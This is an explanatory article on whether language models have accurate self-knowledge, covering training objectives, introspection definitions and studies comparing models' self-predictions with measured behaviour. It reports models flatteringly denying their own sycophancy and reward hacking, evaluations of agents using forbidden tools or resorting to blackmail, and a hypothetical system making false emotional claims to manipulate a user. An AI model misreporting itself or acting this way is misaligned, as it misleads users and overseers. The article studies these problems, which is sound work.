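# Does training for helpfulness leave AI models without accurate self-knowledge, and does self-knowledge cost performance?

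## What is self-knowledge in a language model, and how is it tested?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. Users often ask these assistants which model they are, whether they are sure, or why they gave a certain answer. The model's reply is a self-report, which may be true or false. Self-knowledge is accurate information that a model has about its own behaviour, abilities, internal states or reasons, and that someone can check against the facts. A model could have self-knowledge in this sense without being conscious.

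Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge current assistants have and whether the usual training methods help produce it. Another question is whether producing it would make an assistant worse at its ordinary work.

### How developers make an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to raise that probability. A false sentence scores as well as a true one if it is equally predictable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text in which people or machines describe themselves.

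Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of score to a much smaller set of example conversations. Developers write or collect good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. If some examples contain the assistant's name, the model learns to reproduce it.

In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model directly from the marked pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer gives each a number, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. The scorer may be a second network that predicts people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests. Task reward means any training signal that depends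 on the quality of an answer to a user's request.

A rater can mark down a self-description that looks wrong, but to do so reliably, the rater would need a record of how this particular model behaves, which a comparison of two answers doesn't provide. The training text also doesn't include the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that models can therefore learn only implicit associations between their internal states and words.

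### Five objects of self-knowledge

The simplest thing a model might know about itself is its identity, including which company built it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true statement such as "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably comes from the fine-tuning data or the prompt, so the model need not examine itself to produce it.

A model might also know the limits of its knowledge. For example, an assistant might give the population of a small town and add that it is about 70 per cent sure. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If an assistant is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct.

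Behavioural tendencies are patterns across many conversations, such as how often an assistant drops a correct answer when the user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that such a rate exists only as a policy in the weights and that no single run of the network represents it. That would make the rate harder for the model to report than a property of its next reply.

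Another kind of self-knowledge is knowing what caused an answer. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a medical assistant that diagnoses acid reflux. If the assistant relied on the user's suggestion, an accurate explanation of the diagnosis would mention it. Assistants readily produce such explanations, but some are plainly false. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its reply included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times.

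The last kind of self-knowledge concerns present internal states, meaning what is happening in the network when the question is asked. For example, someone might interrupt an assistant halfway through a story and ask which ending it is heading for. Such answers are hard to check, so Geiping uses questions that have a recorded answer. Some models route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a question might be which expert ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right about once in 256 tries.

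Success with one of these objects is poor evidence of success with the others. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own short replies, but the training did not help on related tests such as coordinating with copies of the same model. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which models gave stable, human-like reports of their personality that did not match their behaviour, and other work in which models misjudged grammar when asked about it, although they had the underlying competence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) compared several introspective abilities in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The ability to disown words that the experimenter had inserted into the model's reply depended on an earlier layer than two of the other abilities, which suggests separate mechanisms.

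### Ignorance, inability to report, and misreporting

Suppose an assistant says that it never gives way under pressure, but a test shows that it does so in a third of cases. There are three possible explanations, and the transcript looks the same under each. The assistant may lack information about this tendency. It may have the information in a form that guides its behaviour but that it cannot put into words. Or it may be able to report the information, but its training may favour a more flattering answer. This last case is misreporting, which raises a question of honesty that ignorance does not.

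Examining a model's activations helps somewhat in testing its self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints (saved copies) from every stage of its training. They gave it nine numbered sentences, added an artificial pattern to its activations during one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right in 98.3 per cent of trials, while the model was right in 11.1 per cent, which is chance. In the released base model, the probe was right in 99.1 per cent of trials and the model in 89.6 per cent.

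The model seems to have information that it does not report, but it is unclear what "having" information means here. The same probe reached 37.2 per cent on an untrained network with random weights. The model may be unable to use a trace that an outsider can decode, and Rubin and colleagues grant that their probe does not show which features the model draws on when it answers.

A model acting on information is better evidence that it has that information. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random hidden weights on five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about noise and little about price when choosing between washing machines. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights. At an early checkpoint,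 the model's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the weights it stated hardly matched the ones implied by its choices (0.25). At a later checkpoint, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to state weights. Experiments that removed layers of the fine-tuning suggest that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues guess that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could reach them there.

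Misreporting is harder to establish. One sign of it is that a model answers correctly when the prompt changes but adds no facts about the case. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a model whose text normally denied any tampering with its activations detected it far more often after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Similarly, on one evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar found that questions about harmful behaviour by any named model got uniform denials, while the same questions about AI agents in general got graded and partly accurate answers. They concede that their experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

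### How researchers score a self-report

A test of self-knowledge needs a measured fact to compare with the model's report. Measuring a behavioural tendency requires running the model many times. The sycophancy test that Blandfort and Pawar used measures how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The model then predicts its own rates (a self-prediction), and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects.

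A model that predicts its own behaviour well may still lack self-knowledge, because it may be relying on how assistants behave in general. To control for this, experimenters ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general", or give another model the same information and have it make the prediction. Self-reports are evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that they are more accurate than the answers from these controls.

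In a hypothetical test, an experimenter measures how often an assistant gives in across five subject areas, then asks it how often it would give in on each one and how often a capable AI assistant would.

| Subject | Measured rate | Answer about "you" | Answer about AI assistants in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Geography | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| History | 35% | 15% | 30% |
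| Law | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Philosophy | 60% | 25% | 45% |

The model's answers about "you" correlate with the measured rates at 0.94, but its answers about assistants in general correlate at 0.95, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of self-knowledge. The model has evidently learned that assistants yield more easily on questions that are open to argument, and applied this to itself. Asking about "you" only made the answers more flattering. They are on average 18 percentage points below the measured rates, compared with 3 points for the general question.

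The result would be more informative if the assistant had a quirk, such as giving way on arithmetic where most assistants stand firm. The general question would miss the quirk, so a self-report that caught it would beat the control. A test can therefore detect self-knowledge only where the model differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behavior that is particular to it as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 on a test of which subjects are hard for models, because models mostly struggle with the same subjects, and as much as 0.97 on tests of whether an agent follows policy. Failing to beat the control is weak evidence against self-knowledge when the share is low, and much stronger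 evidence when it is high.

A model could learn even about its own quirks from outside sources, such as a published description in its training data. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, to predict Llama's replies, using the same record of those replies. For example, the models had to predict whether Llama's next number would be even. On new sets of questions, Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. The researchers also compared each model with a baseline of always giving the most common answer, because if a model's replies are even numbers 80 per cent of the time, it can score 80 per cent by always predicting "even".

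An advantage of this kind is evidence of privileged access, which means knowing something about oneself that an equally capable outsider could not learn as well from the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which other people must infer from your face, your words or a physiological measurement. It is less clear what a fair outsider would be for a model. Geiping asks whether the outsider should also know the initial weights and the order of the training data. Lindsey describes another possible explanation for the Llama result, which is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself.

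Claims about internal states need one more control, because a model may be able to infer the answer from the input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models.

### What counts as introspection

Much of this literature uses the word "introspection", but researchers disagree about which self-reports qualify. The least demanding requirement is accuracy. Most researchers require more, because a model may describe itself accurately just by repeating a phrase it learned in training, such as Lindsey's example, "a transformer-based language model". Lindsey also requires the report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.

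Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition of introspection requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. Their test case is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini could sometimes infer from the style of its own text whether the setting was high or low, and since the setting had shaped the text, they count this as a minimal form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that a patient who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever has not introspected. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and when asked for a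 "crazy" sentence, they reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

Singh and colleagues think privileged access is also insufficient. They want evidence of second-order representations, in which the model represents its own state *as* a state. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would contain no such representation, even though it would be accurate and no one who saw only the input could match it. Lindsey lists a similar criterion. His experiments use concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a concept to a running model and asking whether the model notices. He says they do not directly demonstrate that models meet the criterion.

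Some philosophers would not call this introspection even then. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection needs a subject who persists through it, and that a stored chat history does not create such a subject. She adds that a person who feels hunger cannot wonder whose hunger it is, whereas a model that estimates sampling temperature from a text could be reading another system's text. She considers functional self-monitoring far too common among complex systems to count as introspection.

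Her objection doesn't affect the narrower notion of self-knowledge, since a user who wants to know whether an assistant will give way under pressure needs a correct answer, however the assistant arrives at it. Lindsey himself would keep "introspection" for access to internal states and use "self-knowledge" or "self-modelling" when a model predicts what it would do. Causal dependence still matters in practice. If developers write a description of a model into its training data and later training changes the behaviour, the description becomes false, whereas a report that depended on the behaviour would change with it.

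## Why might rewarding only good answers leave self-descriptions inaccurate?

When further training changes how a model behaves, its self-descriptions stay accurate only if they change too. Several researchers argue that ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, because it gives a model no incentive to be right about itself. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. A model's only incentives come from the scores that its answers to the training prompts receive.
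2. Nearly all of those prompts ask about something other than the model, such as a program or a historical event.
3. Knowing about itself does not help the model answer them.
4. When a prompt does ask about the model, the grader has no record of the model's behaviour to check the answer against.

If all four are true, training doesn't favor accurate self-descriptions over inaccurate ones. To conclude that the model's self-descriptions will be inaccurate, we also have to assume that accuracy is unlikely to arise another way. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption and about whether self-knowledge helps with tasks.

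### Who makes the argument

Perez and Long (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They asked whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence of morally important states such as pain, and thought that existing models' statements could not, because those statements reflect human-written text, raters' preferences and the instructions in the prompt. This reasoning applies equally to self-reports unrelated to consciousness. In another paper from the same year, summarised in *Introspective Capabilities in LLMs*, Long asked how far future systems might give reliable self-reports. In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) list the lack of "direct routes to self-knowledge" in training data as the first of five objections to machine introspection, although they think language models may be better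 at introspection than people are.

More recent work uses the argument to explain experimental results. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about their own behaviour fitted other models almost as well. They suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that "nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies". *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes the finding that models often explain their own behaviour wrongly. It suggests, more tentatively, that one reason may be that post-training (everything after pretraining) rewards accurate statements about external facts but not about the model itself.

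### The argument as a formula

In reinforcement learning for task reward, developers adjust a model to increase this quantity:

*J*(π) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], with *x* drawn from *D* and *y* drawn from π(· | *x*)

Here π is the model, treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. *D* is the collection of training prompts, *x* is one prompt, *y* is the model's answer to it, and *R* is the score for that answer. E stands for the average, so *J* is the model's average score on its training prompts.

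Suppose two models, A and B, respond identically to every prompt in *D*. *D* contains questions about code, history and medicine, but not "How often do you drop a correct answer when a user objects?" Both models do this 30 per cent of the time, but when asked, A answers "about 30 per cent" and B answers "never". Since *J* is an average over the prompts in *D*, *J*(A) = *J*(B). Adding more prompts on which the models agree would leave their scores equal.

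The other training methods have the same property. Supervised fine-tuning replaces *R* with the log-probability that the model gives to the example answer, and DPO uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers in each marked pair. In both cases, two models that give the same probabilities to the training answers get the same total, even if they differ on other inputs.

Among models that would score equally well, several other factors determine which one training produces. One is the starting point, since a self-description left over from pretraining may survive. Developers often penalise moving too far from the starting model, which favours whatever that model said about itself, true or not. Another factor is generalisation. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an update that improves the code it writes can also change what it says about itself.

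Model A describes itself accurately and does every training task as well as B, so accurate self-description does not by itself lower the score. Any loss in performance would have to come from the process of turning a model like B into one like A.

In practice, some training prompts do ask about the model. If their share is ε, the objective becomes:

*J*(π) = (1 − ε) *J*(task) + ε *J*(self)

The score *R* depends only on the prompt and the answer, but whether "I never give way" is true depends on what the model does in other conversations. An assistant that never gives way and one that gives way 30 per cent of the time therefore get the same score for that sentence. If the task prompts don't favour one self-description over another, the self-questions can determine which one the model learns, given enough training, even when ε is small.

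### Would self-knowledge help with the training tasks?

The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* goes through the stages of training to defend the premise that self-knowledge doesn't help a model. In pretraining, a model predicts text that people or other models wrote, so it benefits more from understanding those writers than from understanding itself. It also has little reason to connect the word "I" with its own processing, because in nearly all of this text "I" refers to someone else. For example, if a commenter in an online discussion starts to describe what they see when they look inward, even excellent access to its own states would hardly help the model predict the rest of the comment.

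A reader commenting on *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* objects that models do get practice at predicting the results of introspection, because the internet is full of people introspecting. But the reader calls this "training in acting". A model might become good at introspection to better imitate people who introspect, but only if its own processes were similar enough to theirs.

In preference training, a model has to learn what users like. Some sense of its own uncertainty may help, but the essay argues that judging uncertainty requires much less than general introspection. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks is a harder case for the sceptic, because a model might solve more problems if it noticed that its approach was failing. The essay argues that the model can notice this by rereading its own work, just as it could criticise a stranger's proof. It adds that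 this kind of training builds on moderate competence and may not be able to create an ability the model lacked.

This argument is mostly reasoning about what would be useful, and such reasoning can be wrong. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues' results with OLMo 3 fit it poorly. The model learned from pretraining alone to locate the pattern they had added to its activations, although nobody had set out to reward this. The premise may still hold for behavioural tendencies.

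### What a model says when nothing rewards accuracy

A model with no incentive to describe itself accurately still has to get its self-description from somewhere. *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) discusses a related problem with the assistant character as a whole. One reader in the discussion of *the void* took its main insight to be that the character came from a "highly underspecified starting point", which partly filled up with whatever people say about language models.

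*Alignment fine tuning is character writing* describes something similar in role-play. A model could not play an original character well from a short description, but when the prompt contained the full text of a story about her, it could answer as she would, even in situations far removed from the story. The author warns that a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) will fall back on crude stereotypes if the persona is vague. These are one writer's informal observations, but they suggest why an assistant with little information about itself might describe a stereotypical assistant.

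It follows that the argument predicts generic self-descriptions, which will be wrong only where the assistant differs from most others.

### No incentive and a wrong incentive

If no reward depends on what a model says about itself, training is as likely to preserve an accurate self-description as an inaccurate one. Rewarding inaccurate self-descriptions is worse, because it can make a model wrong about itself where it was previously right.

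Suppose an assistant abandons correct answers 30 per cent of the time when users push back. During training, it is asked whether it ever does this, and a rater scores three possible replies. The rater has never measured the assistant's behaviour, so has to judge the replies by how they sound.

| Self-report | Rater's score out of 10 | Squared error if the true rate is 30% | Squared error if the true rate is 5% |
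|---|---|---|---|
| "Never. I stand by an answer when I know it is right." | 6 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| "Occasionally, perhaps one time in twenty. Like any AI, I make mistakes." | 8 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| "Yes, in about three cases out of ten." | 3 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The rater likes the modest reply, finds the confident one acceptable, and marks down the accurate one because it makes the assistant look unreliable and its figure looks invented. If the assistant starts out giving each reply a third of the time, its average score is about 5.7. Reinforcement learning makes replies more common if they score above the average and less common if they score below it, so the accurate reply becomes rarer. The rater is being honest and sensible in preferring the reply that sounds most reasonable, since they have only the text to go on.

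The last two columns show how a different grader would score the replies, using the squared difference between the stated rate and the true one, so lower is better. When the true rate changes from 30 to 5 per cent, the best reply changes too, but the rater's scores stay the same. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses this kind of grader. The researchers train a separate role within the model, called an observer, to answer questions about the assistant. In one training task, the observer states how likely the assistant is to show some behaviour after an edit to the prompt. The researchers estimate the true probability by sampling the assistant's replies and reward the observer according to the squared error, which they call a Brier score, so the assistant's behaviour becomes an input to *R* in the formula.

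Developers, as well as raters, can create the wrong incentives. Perez and Long point out that developers may train a model to make statements about AI consciousness that match their own beliefs, which could be mistaken. Training a romantic chatbot to appeal to users could reward it for claiming to have emotions, even if nobody intended this. Modest claims are no easier to check. *Introspective Capabilities in LLMs* quotes a chatbot's statement that its replies come from "patterns and data, not personal reflection or awareness". A rater may well prefer that to a stranger answer, but can't tell which is true.

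Imitating training text can also make a model's self-descriptions inaccurate. According to *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, when a training example involves introspection, the model almost always learns to give the answer that language models give in the training text, whatever it might have observed about itself. A model could then have introspective abilities but learn never to use them when someone asks. The post's example is that models can't correctly report how many tokens a sentence contains, although its author thinks they probably have this information. A commenter doubts that they do, because little in training would require an exact count. If the commenter is right, models fail at this because they lack the information, so the example doesn't show that training suppresses introspection.

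A false self-report could even raise a system's score on an ordinary task. Perez and Long imagine a system that says it will feel sad unless the user looks something up for it. If the user does so and the system's answer improves, the system gets a higher reward for having made the false statement, although nobody was grading it as a self-description. They call this possibility more speculative than the others.

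The two problems have different remedies. If training gives a model no incentive to describe itself accurately, developers have to add one or supply the missing information some other way. If the problem is a wrong incentive, it may help just to stop grading self-descriptions. Perez and Long propose using a text classifier during preference training to find and discard examples that contain self-reports about morally important states. This would remove the bias that raters introduce, but it would not teach the model anything about itself.

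The two problems should also produce different errors. A wrong incentive should produce errors in the direction that raters like, and these should grow as preference training continues. On six of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, where a high rate is harmful, models gave lower answers about "you" than about AI agents in general, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave higher answers about "you" on a test of ability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, and there was no effect on a measure with no good or bad direction. This looks like a bias towards flattering answers, although the researchers added the analysis after seeing their results and treat it as descriptive. Preference training may not be the cause, because people also describe themselves flatteringly and models could have learned this from human writing. Comparing the same model before and after preference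 training would help to settle this.

### How self-knowledge could arise anyway

The formula shows that accurate and inaccurate self-descriptions can earn the same reward, but not that models' self-descriptions are inaccurate. Models can answer many questions that were not in their training prompts, because what they learn from some questions carries over to others. A missing reward is therefore weak evidence of a missing ability, and the argument needs a reason why learning would carry over less well to questions about the model itself. One plausible reason is that the training text lacks the relevant facts. A model can learn a country's capital from documents written before its training, but those documents could not record how often this particular assistant gives way under pressure, because the assistant did not exist yet.

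**Usefulness for tasks.** If self-knowledge improves a model's answers, then models A and B no longer respond identically to the training prompts, and A scores higher. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* considers this the most likely source of introspection. A model that recognises a question is too hard for it can say so in its reasoning and avoid making something up. This may be more efficient than memorising which questions it can answer. Brodsky, in *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, quotes David Cox of IBM Research, who was not entirely surprised that models can monitor themselves to some degree, insofar as this makes them better at the task developers are optimising for. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* suggests that training a model's character, safety or ability to act as an agent may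 also reward self-knowledge. Perez and Long add that pretraining text now includes conversations people have had with ChatGPT and posted online. A model similar to ChatGPT could predict this text partly by working out what it would say itself.

Self-knowledge that arises this way may be narrow. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares it to early animals' ability to tell day from night, which was useful but would not have given them colour vision or the ability to recognise objects. Similarly, a model might learn when to look something up without learning how often it gives in to users. Li expects that some forms of introspection, such as identifying which part of the network performed a computation, are unrelated to ordinary post-training and unlikely to emerge from it.

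To test whether models become better at describing themselves because self-knowledge is useful, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks where the best action depends on a fact about the model, such as whether it already knows an answer or needs to search for it. Another copy would get similar tasks but be told in the prompt whether to search. Neither would see any questions about itself. If only the copy that had to decide became better at reporting what it knows, that would be good evidence that usefulness is responsible. The evidence would be stronger if disrupting the internal representation behind the report also lowered the model's score on the tasks.

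Perez and Long suggest that a model with a strong general tendency to give true answers may also give them about itself, including in cases that training never covered. This could correct a model that misreports what it knows about itself, but it is less clear how it could help a model that lacks that knowledge. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* points out that a model can be sincere about its own actions and still describe them wrongly. The post on how training affects introspection also expresses doubt that training can separate honesty from things that merely correlate with it.

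A suitable test would train a model to answer truthfully only about the outside world, then ask it about its own quirks. If its self-reports became more accurate than answers to the same questions about assistants in general, the honesty training would have carried over to self-description and brought out something the model already knew. If its answers became less flattering but didn't match its own behaviour any better, the training would have removed a bias without adding self-knowledge.

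**Data about the model.** Developers can include true statements about a model in its training examples, and the model then describes itself correctly by imitating them. The same post presumes that this is the main reason models answer any questions about themselves correctly. The objective favours accurate self-descriptions here, but only because someone outside the model found out the facts and wrote them down. Binder and colleagues would give such reports less weight than people's introspective reports, because the model would be answering from what its training data imply and not from its internal states.

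This explanation is the easiest to check. If it is right, leaving the statements out of training should remove the accurate self-report, and replacing them with false ones should produce a false self-report even if the behaviour stays the same. Perez and Long also mention influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change without particular training documents. Influence functions could show whether a self-report comes from a factual description of the model or from something like science fiction about AI.

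A model's behaviour and its self-description could also come from the same source, in which case neither has to be learned from the other. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* illustrates this with Spider-Man. A model that writes his dialogue can have him name the virtues he values in one scene and refuse to join a villain in another. The two scenes agree because both draw on the model's information about Spider-Man, and the model never has to examine its own thoughts. The assistant may be a similar character. If fine-tuning on risky choices changes the model's internal description of the assistant to something like "likes risks", the assistant will both take risks and call itself a risk-taker. A shared source could also explain why the model in Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's experiment learned to state the hidden preferences of fictitious characters without being trained to state them.

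If a model's behaviour and its self-reports both come from the same internal description, accurate self-description needs no incentive of its own. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the model's behaviour in one direction and then back, without describing that behaviour in the training data. If the two share a cause, the self-reports should change with the behaviour both times, and changing the internal description directly should change both. If the self-reports came from documents about the model instead, they would not change.

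## How accurately do today's assistants describe themselves?

If models learn a generic picture of AI assistants, a model's self-description should fit other models about as well as it fits the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested this between June and August 2026 on twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six entries were three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

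### Predicted and measured behaviour

The researchers measured nine kinds of behaviour. On exam questions, they measured how often the model was right, how often it dropped a correct answer when a user objected, and how often it picked an answer it believed was wrong because that answer earned more points. They also compared its decisions about loans, jobs or parole for applicants from different demographic groups, and counted how often it lied under pressure. For the remaining four, they had the model work as an agent and recorded whether it used a forbidden tool, broke an airline's policy for a customer, handed the customer over to a human, or resorted to acts such as blackmail when something threatened its goal.

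The score is again the correlation between predicted and measured rates, taken across conditions such as exam subjects or types of scenario. These are the averages across models and evaluations:

| Information available | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
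| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
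| The other models' measured rates | Nobody (the rates are simply averaged) | 0.53 |

A model's self-report is almost useless when it is based only on a description of the situation. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, said that it would give in to an objecting user 0 per cent of the time in every subject. Seeing the exact questions helps, but it helps about as much when the model is asked about AI agents in general, as the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Seeing its own record also helps a model, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted more accurately from the same record.

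Comparing a model's answers with the figure of 0.35 for other models' answers is slightly unfair to the model, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared models one at a time, scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and then against every other model's. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. A difference of 0.02 is about what we would expect if self-descriptions were almost entirely generic. On two evaluations, the difference had looked larger in the data the researchers used to develop their methods, but it disappeared in the final test.

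Models may still make some use of their own processing when they see the exact questions. In a side experiment, six models predicted one another's exam results, with each model identified by name. Their predictions about another model fitted their own results (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). A model apparently works through the question and bases its forecast on how that goes, even when the forecast is about another model. Adding self-predictions made from the exact questions also slightly improved predictions based on other models' behaviour, mainly on sycophancy and the demographic comparisons. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this improvement could come from a generic reading of the questions that the other models happened not to share.

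### Ruling out noisy measurements

Low correlations could also come from imprecise measurements. If a model gives in on 6 of 20 questions, its measured rate is 30 per cent, but another 20 questions could easily give 20 or 40 per cent. So even a perfect forecast of the true rates would not match the measured rates exactly.

To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar treated the measured rates as true and simulated pairs of repeat measurements. The correlation between the two simulated sets is the reliability, and its square root is the noise ceiling, the correlation expected from a perfect forecast. For example, a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8, so a forecast that correlates at 0.4 reaches half the ceiling.

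The researchers discarded combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5 or in which the model's behaviour never varied, leaving 93 of 108. They based this choice only on measured behaviour, so it could not favour one prediction method over another. When models were shown the exact questions, their median self-prediction reached 27 per cent of its ceiling, so noise explains little of the shortfall. On the agent tasks, however, models were shown only the opening of a long interaction, and predicting the rest may be hard even for a model with accurate self-knowledge.

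### The flattering shift

Asking models about "you" makes their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, the average shift was 0.15, and the largest was 0.32, for reward hacking (picking wrong answers that earn more points). The average shift fell to 0.09 when the models saw the exact questions.

Models seem to answer a question about "you" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and a question about a typical assistant with an estimate of frequency. When six of the models answered both versions of the same items, they gave exactly zero for themselves and a higher figure for AI agents in 27 per cent of pairs, and did the reverse in 3 per cent. A more explicit question can also make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put its average rate of reward hacking at 75 per cent, but at zero when the prompt specified that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

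### Do more capable models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier and smaller models on four evaluations, leaving out the agent tasks because some frontier models behaved almost identically across conditions on them. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models. When the models saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones, but the frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

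The study did not detect a difference between the two groups, but this does not show that they are equally good. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.02 gain runs from −0.12 to +0.17, and a gain of 0.17 would be large next to an average correlation of 0.04. Before seeing the test results, the researchers had decided to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, so the whole interval would have had to lie between −0.05 and +0.05 to show equivalence. Across all twelve entries, those with better exam results tended to describe themselves somewhat better (a correlation of 0.48), but chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in eight. A larger set of models might reveal a real trend.

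### Judgements about language

A model's preference between two sentences should be easier to report than a behavioural tendency, because the model computes the probabilities that determine the preference as it processes the sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models' answers about language matched these probabilities. The models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and none had extra training for the task.

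The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

ΔDirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

ΔMeta = log *P*("1") − log *P*("2"), after a question asking which sentence is better

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. ΔDirect shows which sentence the model is more likely to produce, and ΔMeta shows which one it picks when asked. The researchers asked each question with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out. If a model can consult its own preferences, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows another model's ΔDirect.

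Song and colleagues included copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights, to check that any advantage did not come from similarity alone. They also measured how closely each pair of models agreed in ΔDirect, and tested whether a model predicted itself better than expected from this similarity.

The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and was not significantly higher than the correlation with a near-identical model's probabilities. The answers and the probabilities were both accurate, so the low correlation doesn't mean the models misunderstood the question. A second experiment, which asked models to choose between two possible next words, also found no advantage for a model predicting itself. Some of the texts were random sequences of words, which have no right next word, so the two measures could not agree on them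 just because both were correct.

This may not be a failure of self-knowledge, because the prompts ask about English, and a model can answer them from what it has read about grammar, perhaps without ever attempting to report its own probabilities. The experiments show that a model's explicit judgements differ from its own preferences, which is weaker evidence about what it could report if asked directly about itself. Song and colleagues also call their finding a null result and accept that larger, closed models might do better. They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they fine-tuned models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were.

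### Explaining a single answer

Users more often want to know why an assistant gave a particular answer. The true cause is usually unknown, but researchers can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this test. Their system samples many responses to a prompt, picks an unexpected behaviour, and has an investigating model try prompt edits that might remove it.

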